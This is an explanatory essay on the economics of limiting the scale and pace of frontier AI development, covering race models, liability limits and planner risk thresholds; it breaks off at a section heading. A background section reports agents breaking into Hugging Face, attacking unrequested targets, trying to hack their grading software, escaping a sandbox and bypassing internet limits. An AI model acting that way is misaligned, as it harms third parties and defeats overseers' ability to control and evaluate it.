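# Limits on the Scale and Pace of Frontier AI Development as a Remedy for Unpriced Catastrophic Risk

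## What a limit on quantity is, and the ideas needed to judge one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each decides how fast to build its next system and how much testing and safety research to do. If the system works, the developer earns revenue and gains ground on its rivals. If the system causes a catastrophe, the developer can lose everything it has but no more, while the damage to everyone else could be many times what the company was ever worth.

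Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a training run that would add $10 billion to its value. The run carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and do $100 trillion of damage to other people. The developer's own expected loss is a thousandth of its value, or $1 billion, so it expects to gain about $9 billion from the run. Everyone else's expected loss is $100 billion. When all the losses are counted, the run is worthwhile only if it brings other people more than about $91 billion in benefits.

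Economists who model AI races assume the same asymmetry. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from stopping entirely to racing at full speed. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms bear no other loss. Fudenberg and Koh add that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses.

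A limit on the scale or pace of development is one proposed remedy. A government would cap how much of something a developer may have or do, instead of charging the developer for the danger it creates.

### Externalities, prices and quantities

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Overfishing is a standard example. A boat that lands an extra tonne of cod keeps the whole sale price, but every boat in the fishery loses from the smaller stock next year. An externality is unpriced when the decider pays nothing for it. The $100 billion expected loss to other people in the training run example is unpriced.

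Governments can correct an externality with a price instrument, which is a tax, fee or liability rule that sets the cost of an activity but not its amount. With a fuel tax, the government sets a charge per litre and drivers decide how much to drive, so nobody knows in advance exactly how much fuel they will burn. Liability works this way too, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to do less.

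A quantity limit fixes how much of something a developer may have or do, and lets the cost of complying vary. Under a fishing quota, for example, a regulator might allow the fleet to land 10,000 tonnes this year, and boat owners bear whatever it costs to stay within that limit. For AI, the limit might apply to computing power, a system's capability, the speed at which capability grows, or the danger itself.

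A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result from a tax or a quota. Regulators never know this much, and their mistakes have different effects under each. If drivers mind a fuel tax less than the government expected, they will burn more fuel than it wanted. A fishing quota keeps the catch at the planned level but may cost boat owners far more than anyone foresaw. The economist Martin Weitzman set out this comparison in 1974, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to the pace of AI development. A rule that fixes how a developer divides up its computing power makes the dates for new systems predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a cap on the risk leaves the dates uncertain.

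Either kind of rule should aim at the social optimum, the level of risk and pace that a planner who counts everyone's benefits and losses would choose. This level is usually above zero. Banning all boats from a fishery would prevent overfishing, but nobody would get any fish. Delaying AI also means losing benefits, and some of the people who call for a slower pace feel that loss keenly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure for it arrived. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A limit can therefore be too strict as well as too loose.

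### Capability and safety capacity

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Economic models usually reduce it to a single index. Gan's index runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Real systems are more uneven than a single index can show, and two systems with the same score could be dangerous in quite different ways.

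A developer's safety capacity is the safety knowledge, staff, compute, testing and security that make its systems less dangerous. Compute means the specialised chips that AI runs on and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. If capability is a car's top speed, safety capacity is its brakes and the skill of its driver. A car with bad brakes may be dangerous at a speed that would be fine with good ones. For the same reason, some proposals tie the permitted level of capability to the developer's safety capacity.

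Safety knowledge is the part of safety capacity that the models treat as a stock, measured by how much it scales down the danger. In Gan's model, a stock S multiplies the danger by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger of the current system and every later one. To produce this knowledge, the developer must use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train a stronger system. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. Gan points out that nobody has measured it.

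Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety improves at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and that the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. Waiting is then enough to reduce the danger, whereas in Gan's model it helps only to the extent that somebody learns something in the meantime.

### From a monthly hazard to a probability

The hazard rate measures the danger as the likelihood, expressed as a rate per month, that the catastrophe strikes at a given moment if it has not struck already. For example, a light bulb's hazard rate is the chance that it fails this month, given that it still works today.

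Hazards add up over time, and probabilities don't quite. Write H for the total hazard over some period. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in that period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the total hazard is H = 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is a little under 12 percent because each month's hazard matters only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Over ten years at the same rate, H reaches 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

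Unlike a probability, the hazard rate can also go above one. In Gan's scenario, the hazard for developers running at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month over a year and a half. One month at that final rate would carry the same 70 percent risk as ten years at 0.01 a month. The hazard over the whole period adds up to about 1.39, which the formula converts to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative. Gan fitted the scenario to the 75 percent, which comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

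Hazards from different companies also add up. Three developers that each run a hazard of 0.01 a month have a combined hazard of 0.03 a month, or roughly a 30 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. This makes the hazard rate convenient to cap. A risk ceiling caps the hazard rate itself, as judged by assessors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of 1 percent a month per company.

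### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is danger that accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability exists or is in use. For example, a system that might act against its developer's intentions has more chances to do so the longer it runs.

Step hazard is the danger that comes with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Training a stronger system creates something whose properties nobody yet knows, whether the step takes a month or a year.

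Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch of the climb. A slower climb means more days at altitude but the same number of stretches. Slowing down by itself therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. It lowers the total hazard only if safety capacity improves enough in the extra time.

### The bank leverage ratio

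A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total exposure. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Total exposure is roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised to pay. The international standard known as Basel III sets the minimum ratio at 3 percent, so a bank with $3 billion of capital may have at most $100 billion of exposure and needs more capital to grow beyond that. People use this rule as a model for AI because it lets a bank grow as large as it likes if its capital grows too. The rule also doesn't rely on the bank's own opinion of how risky its loans are. A leverage-style constraint on AI would limit a developer's capability, scale or growth in proportion to its safety capacity, which takes the place of the bank's capital.

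### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, most of this was theory. That changed largely because of what developers' own systems did during testing. In July of that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that disregards its instructions in the same way could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but he also concedes that similar, milder incidents had happened at his own company.

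The companies then began to slow themselves down. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. OpenAI announced another pause in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

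Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that same month. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he cited the growing share of the work of building new AI systems that AI had started to do, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control those systems. He asks companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally asks governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends heavily on this claim about safety productivity.

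The response was unusually warm for an industry of rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter supporting the development of tools to do so. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The critics have a point, since a cap that restricts newcomers more than leaders would raise the leaders' profits whether or not it improved safety.

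By the end of November, the proposals included specific numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sketched a law that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. For the law, he suggested a longer initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

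The same essay proposes something close to a leverage-style constraint. Amodei would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to caps on compute. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. He also wants to keep liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes his view that liability alone cannot ensure safety and agrees, arguing that the incentives do not line up.

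OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which amounts to a quantity limit of zero above some level of capability.

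### The test for a limit

A 14-day wait, a 90-day wait and a permanent ban are very different limits. We can compare them by asking how close each can bring the actual risk to the level a planner would choose, and what the regulator must know to achieve that.

Biologists can survey fish stocks every year, and a regulator can usually cut an overly generous quota before the fish are gone. An AI regulator could not correct its limit after an irreversible catastrophe, and it would have to work from estimates that nobody can check against past catastrophes. It would need at least a rough idea of how the hazard rises with capability, how much safety research lowers it, what people lose when useful systems arrive late, and what rivals do in the meantime.

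Safety productivity may be the hardest of these to estimate. Gan argues that if safety research is productive, a short delay provides a lot of protection and a strict ceiling adds little delay. If the research is unproductive, the same ceiling can mean years of delay. The regulator has to write the rule before it knows how productive the research will be.

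## Why developers take more catastrophic risk than society would accept

A regulator would not need to impose a limit if developers already chose the level of risk a planner would. Economists and lawyers have several explanations for why they don't, which call for different remedies. A developer may be unable to pay for the damage it could do. It may see no point in holding back while its rivals continue. It may also earn too little from safety research that other companies can copy.

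### Limited ability to pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. If an uninsured driver with no savings causes a million-dollar crash, a court can order him to pay, but his victims will get almost nothing. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that AI developers are in the same position. None of them could pay for the largest disasters their systems might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to be careful once the damage exceeds what they own.

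In an illustration with invented numbers, a developer that cares only about its own value is worth $0.8 trillion, and its systems could cause an accident that does $5 trillion of harm. The developer can lose at most $0.8 trillion, so cutting the probability of the accident by one percentage point gains it 1 percent of that in expected value, or $8 billion. Society as a whole gains 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. The developer will therefore turn down a safety measure that achieves this reduction but costs $20 billion, even though the measure is worth $50 billion to society.

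The developer in this example is worth 16 percent of the harm an accident would cause, so it counts only 16 percent of the benefit of preventing one. It has even less reason to make accidents less severe. If its engineers found a way to reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion without changing the probability, the developer would save nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A developer worth $0.8 trillion could in principle pay for a disaster like Katrina, and would then have the right incentive to prevent one, but it could cover only 5 percent of the pandemic's cost. Even for a disaster like Katrina, that incentive depends on a court holding the developer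 responsible. Friedman concedes that his remedy, which makes other developers cover whatever the one at fault cannot pay, would do little if courts rarely held developers responsible.

If a catastrophe ended courts and markets, nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. The developer would lose its $0.8 trillion whether or not the law made it liable, so a stricter liability rule for that event would not change its incentives.

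This model supports a cap on scale. The problem is that a developer can do more harm than it can lose, and slower development alone does not change that. A developer that takes twice as long to build the same system can still do $5 trillion of harm with it. A cap on scale would limit the developer to systems whose worst plausible accident it could pay for, or let its potential for harm grow only as fast as its capital. Setting the cap would require estimating the worst plausible accident in advance, which is hard. No amount of capital would cover a catastrophe that ended courts and markets, so the cap would also have to keep developers from building systems that could cause one.

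### A race in which everyone shares the hazard

Even a monopolist would take too much risk, because its ability to pay for damages is limited. Competition increases that risk further, because one developer's catastrophe can destroy the others too, and each developer takes this into account when deciding how fast to proceed.

The formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first AI. The teams expect this AI to be so powerful that finishing first is worth a great deal, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in determining who wins. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another. One reason is that a team that knows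 it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to win.

Each team in that model decides once, so it cannot watch a rival slow down and then respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can. Information then makes restraint easier, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a similar race, in which companies that skip safety precautions develop faster but may cause a disaster. The companies all take precautions if the risk of disaster is high enough, and if it is low enough they all skip them and are better off for it. Between these levels is what the researchers call a dilemma zone, where companies would do better as a group if they were all safe, but competition leads them to be unsafe. Bova and colleagues judge what society prefers by adding up the companies'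 own payoffs, so the zone would be wider if they also counted the public's losses.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that a developer could keep racing even if it expected winning to leave it worse off. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe (which they call "doom") but slows the firm down.

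In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry as a whole shifts resources from safety to speed, so the risk of doom from AGI rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but the firms race anyway. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

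Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two firms are each worth $100 billion and that AGI carries a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out both firms, whoever builds it. If there is no catastrophe, the firm that builds AGI first gains $50 billion. The expected value of building it first is then 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or minus $10 billion. If the rival builds it first, the firm's expected loss is 0.4 × 100, or $40 billion. Winning is $30 billion better than losing, so both firms race, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

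Elon Musk has given a similar reason for his own change of course. According to Friedman, he told an audience that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". Other executives have said they would rather everyone slowed down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Bueno de Mesquita warns against reading too much virtue into such statements, since a firm may support industry-wide rules simply because they relieve it of the pressure to cut corners.

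In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom more likely when many firms compete, but can make doom less likely when there are only a few, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A compute cap or other limit on each developer's resources could therefore increase the risk of doom in a concentrated industry.

**Putting numbers on the race.** Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much speed the race adds in an invented but detailed scenario. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They always spend 5 percent on safety, and the rest serves customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, the climb from 0 to 1 on his capability index. Each developer maximises

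e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

H is the total hazard from all three developers, so the first factor is the probability that none of them causes a catastrophe. T is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so the second factor makes later rewards worth less. B is what each developer is worth if everyone survives. Π, which Gan sets at three times B, is an extra prize for the developer that ends up leading the market, and p is the probability of winning it. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5, so a developer that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

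Suppose slowing all three developers by a month would lower the total hazard by V. If one rule bound them all, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least 0.25 percent, because they would lose only a month's discounting and their chances of winning the prize would stay the same.

A developer that slows down alone faces a much worse bargain. The total hazard falls by only a third of V, because its two rivals are as dangerous as before. It loses 0.25 percent to discounting like everyone else, and its lower chance of the prize costs it another 2.5 percent. It will accept the month only if a third of V is at least 2.75 percent, so V has to be about 8.3 percent, or 33 times what the common rule requires. For N developers, the general condition is

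V ≥ Nr + (N − 1)κπ

where κ, 0.075 here, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half.

The table shows the results when each part of the problem is removed in turn. Gan reports everything in it except the 37 months, which follows from his formula for finishing dates.

| What developers take into account | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
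|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only their own share of the hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard their research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only their own share of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, most of the way to the 6 percent under a common rule. The size of this effect depends on whether you remove the prize before or after correcting developers' failure to count all the hazard they create. If they already counted all of it, removing the prize would lower the probability only from 33 to 6 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a developer that counts a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including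 a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference between 75 and 6 percent.

Gan did not measure how much real developers care about being first. He assumed that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the 8.3 percent follows from his assumptions and has not been observed. The starting probability of 75 percent at the top of the table is also an assumption. When he starts from 25 percent instead, racing developers need a hazard cut of 1.7 percent to accept a month's delay, about seven times what the common rule requires. The prize then explains 44 percent of the difference on average, so the shared hazard matters more. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, he can't reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would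 lead developers to put more than half their compute into capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give medians in this range, from 5 to 10 percent, although a survey that assumed a rapid takeoff would probably produce higher numbers.

Adding competitors speeds up the race in this model. With two developers, capability research takes 11 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, capability research takes 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 percent. The result agrees with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even though they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms while Gan gives each new developer its own resources.

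The race is a reason to cap the pace of every developer. Developers hurry in large part to get ahead of one another, and a common limit leaves their relative positions unchanged. Restraint by one company is a poor substitute. If one of Gan's three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent.

In theory, total openness would also work. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its research created. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their research secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

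In this model, Gan sets the common rule at 69 months, the pace that is best for the three developers together. He leaves out their customers' gains and everyone else's losses, so the rule is still not the social optimum, and a planner might prefer a slower or faster pace.

The obvious alternative to a cap is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the race to AGI will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. This runs into the judgment-proof problem again, because a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

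### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

Some AI safety methods, such as those for detecting that a model is deceiving its users, work equally well for every developer that adopts them. Friedman points out that others can easily copy or reverse-engineer such tools once they are released, which makes it hard to earn money from them.

Suppose there are three developers like the one in the earlier illustration, each worth $0.8 trillion and each able to cause its own $5 trillion accident. One of them invents a tool that cuts the probability of an accident by one percentage point, and the other two copy it. Society gains $150 billion. The inventor gains only $8 billion, about 5 percent of the total, instead of the 16 percent it would get if no other developer used the tool. If it could charge each rival the full $8 billion that the tool is worth to them, its share would return to 16 percent,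 but a company can't charge much for something its rivals can copy for free.

This calculation changes a little if a rival's accident would also destroy the inventor, who then has a good reason to give the tool away. But every other developer then has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

The appropriate remedy for this problem is to subsidize safety research. A government could fund the research on condition that the results are public, or do the research itself. The case for a subsidy applies to knowledge that others can use. It is much weaker for a developer's spending on securing its own servers, since rivals can't use those protections.

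A subsidy may achieve less than expected while the race continues, because developers can respond to better safety by going faster. Gan tests this by making safety research 25 percent more productive. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if nobody changed pace, but it falls only to 66 percent because developers raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute. Requiring them to devote more compute to safety is also less effective during a race. When every developer must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the probability falls to 54 percent if they keep racing and to 4 percent under a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk without slowing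 the race.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. If safety improves quickly, a firm that matches its pace stays out of danger and still grows almost as fast as one that races, so it gives up less by holding back. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety reduces the downside of hurrying. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, a race remains possible when safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop.

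### Reasons the gap may be smaller

A catastrophe would ruin the developer too, which should make it careful. Fudenberg and Koh show when this is enough to stop a race without government intervention. In their model, α measures how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β how fast they shrink as its rival advances, and g how fast safety improves relative to the fastest possible development. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down, and the firms can sustain a slower pace. Between these levels, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1.

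Self-interest restrains developers when the danger is large enough, but they weigh that danger only against their own profits. They can therefore accept a risk that is far too large for the public, as in the training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Self-interest also fails to restrain the leading firm in this model when safety is already far behind. The firm then races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

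The stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* gives a rough estimate of the gap. If firms can see each other stop, they develop no further than the point where the chance of ruin from continuing equals the proportional increase in profits. A firm whose profits would rise by 2 percent with another month of development would continue until that month carried a 2 percent chance of ruin. If the catastrophe would also cost other people 99 times what the firm is worth, and they would gain nothing from the extra development, a planner who counted their losses would stop at a 0.02 percent chance.

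Founders also stand to lose their own lives, a loss that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so they should be more careful than a company that maximises profit. Yet Friedman reports that Amodei has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent, and Anthropic continues to build frontier systems. The earlier example with two firms suggests why. If the chance of doom in that example rises from 40 to 90 percent, each firm still prefers to be first, by $5 billion, as long as it is certain that its rival would go ahead anyway. Fear of death restrains a founder only if holding back would make the catastrophe less likely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, disputes the usual description of the race and lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

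Reputation and customers provide another check. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or ignores instructions, and they can switch to a competitor. Some of the work that prevents these failures should also help prevent catastrophes, since an agent that reliably follows instructions is less likely to cause either. But customers can only punish failures that they see and survive, and a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe will usually look reliable to its users.

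The most serious objection is that developers don't capture many of the benefits of AI, just as they don't bear many of the losses. If AI cures a disease, the company that built it will earn some revenue, but patients will get most of the value. A developer that ignores the value to patients has a reason to be too cautious. Suppose a developer receives a share b of the total benefits and bears a share c of the total losses. The highest probability of catastrophe it will accept is then b/c times the highest that a planner would accept.

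This ratio can be below one. If the developer worth $0.8 trillion captured 10 percent of the benefits, it would accept only about 60 percent of the risk that a planner would for a $5 trillion catastrophe, because it would bear 16 percent of the loss. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, it would bear 0.8 percent of the loss and accept more than 12 times as much risk as a planner. Uncaptured benefits could therefore eliminate the gap for disasters that a company can largely pay for, but a wide gap would remain for the largest ones.

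They are also a weaker objection to a cap on pace than to a cap on scale. A developer that beats its rival by a month may win the whole market, but the public gets much the same system whoever wins, perhaps a month sooner. In Gan's scenario, a racing developer demands 8.3 percent for a month's delay, and 7.5 points of that come from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

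## How much risk a social planner would accept

A cap should aim for the level of risk a social planner would choose. Economists have tried to calculate that level for AI, and their estimates range from almost zero to more than 90 percent, depending largely on what they assume the future is worth.

### The planner's calculation

Let u(t) be how well off people are at time t if no catastrophe has happened by then. H(t) is the total hazard up to that time, and ρ is the discount rate, which measures the planner's impatience. The planner chooses the path of development that maximises

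W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × e^(−H(t)) × u(t) dt

The integral adds up welfare over all future time. Welfare counts for less the later it arrives, and it counts only if civilisation survives to enjoy it. Faster development raises u(t) early on, but it also raises H(t), which lowers the expected value of everything that comes later. The planner should speed up until

gain from one more unit of pace = added hazard × value of the future at risk

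Here is an example with invented numbers. A planner sets the pace p of development for one year, where 0 is a complete stop and 1 is full speed. The year's benefits are worth 20p − 10p² trillion dollars, so full speed brings $10 trillion, and each extra bit of speed adds less than the one before. The hazard for the year is 0.02p², or 2 percent at full speed. If the future is worth V trillion dollars, the condition becomes

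20 − 20p = 0.04p × V

If V is 500, the best pace is 50 percent of full speed, and the planner accepts a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe that year. If V is 5,000, the best pace falls to 9 percent and the acceptable risk to 0.017 percent. Making the future ten times as valuable cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 30. A developer that earned all the benefits but could lose only $1 trillion would choose 99.8 percent of full speed.

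Environmental economists worked out this kind of problem for pollution, and Gan places his hazard model in that line of work, which includes Cropper (1976) and Clarke and Reed (1994). In these models, polluting more lets people consume more, but accumulated pollution makes an irreversible collapse more likely. The planner cuts pollution until the consumption lost equals the expected loss avoided.

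In such models, restraint makes sense only to the extent that it lowers the hazard. If the collapse might come whatever anyone does, future benefits are less likely to arrive, so the planner has a reason to consume more now.

### Richer or longer lives

The most direct application to AI is by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and he asks how long society should run it. The answer is until

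v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the hazard, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

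How long this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling your income adds the same amount to your wellbeing whether you start from $20,000 or $2 million. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 2 percent.

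The hazard matters just as much. If it is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values γ takes. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, and nobody knows today which is closer to the truth.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking to get AI at all. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

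| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth only slightly more than 10 percent growth, because money can't raise wellbeing past a ceiling. Longer lives make a far bigger difference, because a year of life gained from a cure is worth as much as a year lost to a catastrophe, and in this model extra years don't lose value the way extra money does.

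A lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the risk a planner would accept. In the pace example, a more valuable future always called for more caution, because the benefits of speed stayed the same. In Jones's model, however, AI can change the value of the future itself. He tries a much lower discount rate for the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans don't change, because there is more to lose, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI also doubles lifespans.

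In the second result, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 91 percent. Jones adds the death rate to the discount rate, for a total of 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A steady stream of welfare is worth 11 times as much at the lower rate, so the gamble pays off on average if the chance of winning is better than 1 in 11.

Few people would take that bet on humanity's behalf, and the model's treatment of life and death helps explain why its planner would. The planner adds up years of life, including those of people not yet born, and if the birth rate stays constant, longer lives make the population grow permanently faster. Jones checks a version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, and doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. The planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death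 of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel these are different, which could lower the cutoffs.

The calculation also omits the option of taking the gamble later, and this omission matters more for a cap on pace. A planner who could get the same benefits a few years later at half the risk might well wait, even if today's risk were below the cutoff.

### Paying to lower the risk

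A planner can also spend money on safety, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much. U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual U.S. GDP per person.

In Jones's main scenario, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

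These figures count only people alive today. If the planner also counts an equal number of future people and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best share of GDP rises to 29.5 percent.

Jones then runs the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk is very small or because spending does little to reduce it. A planner who doesn't know how effectively spending reduces the risk therefore can't tell whether to spend a tenth of GDP or nothing.

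The model also doesn't limit how fast a research field can grow. It would be hard to find enough qualified people to spend even 1 percent of GDP on AI safety next year, so a planner might have to rely more on slowing AI development while the safety field grows.

### Waiting to learn about harms

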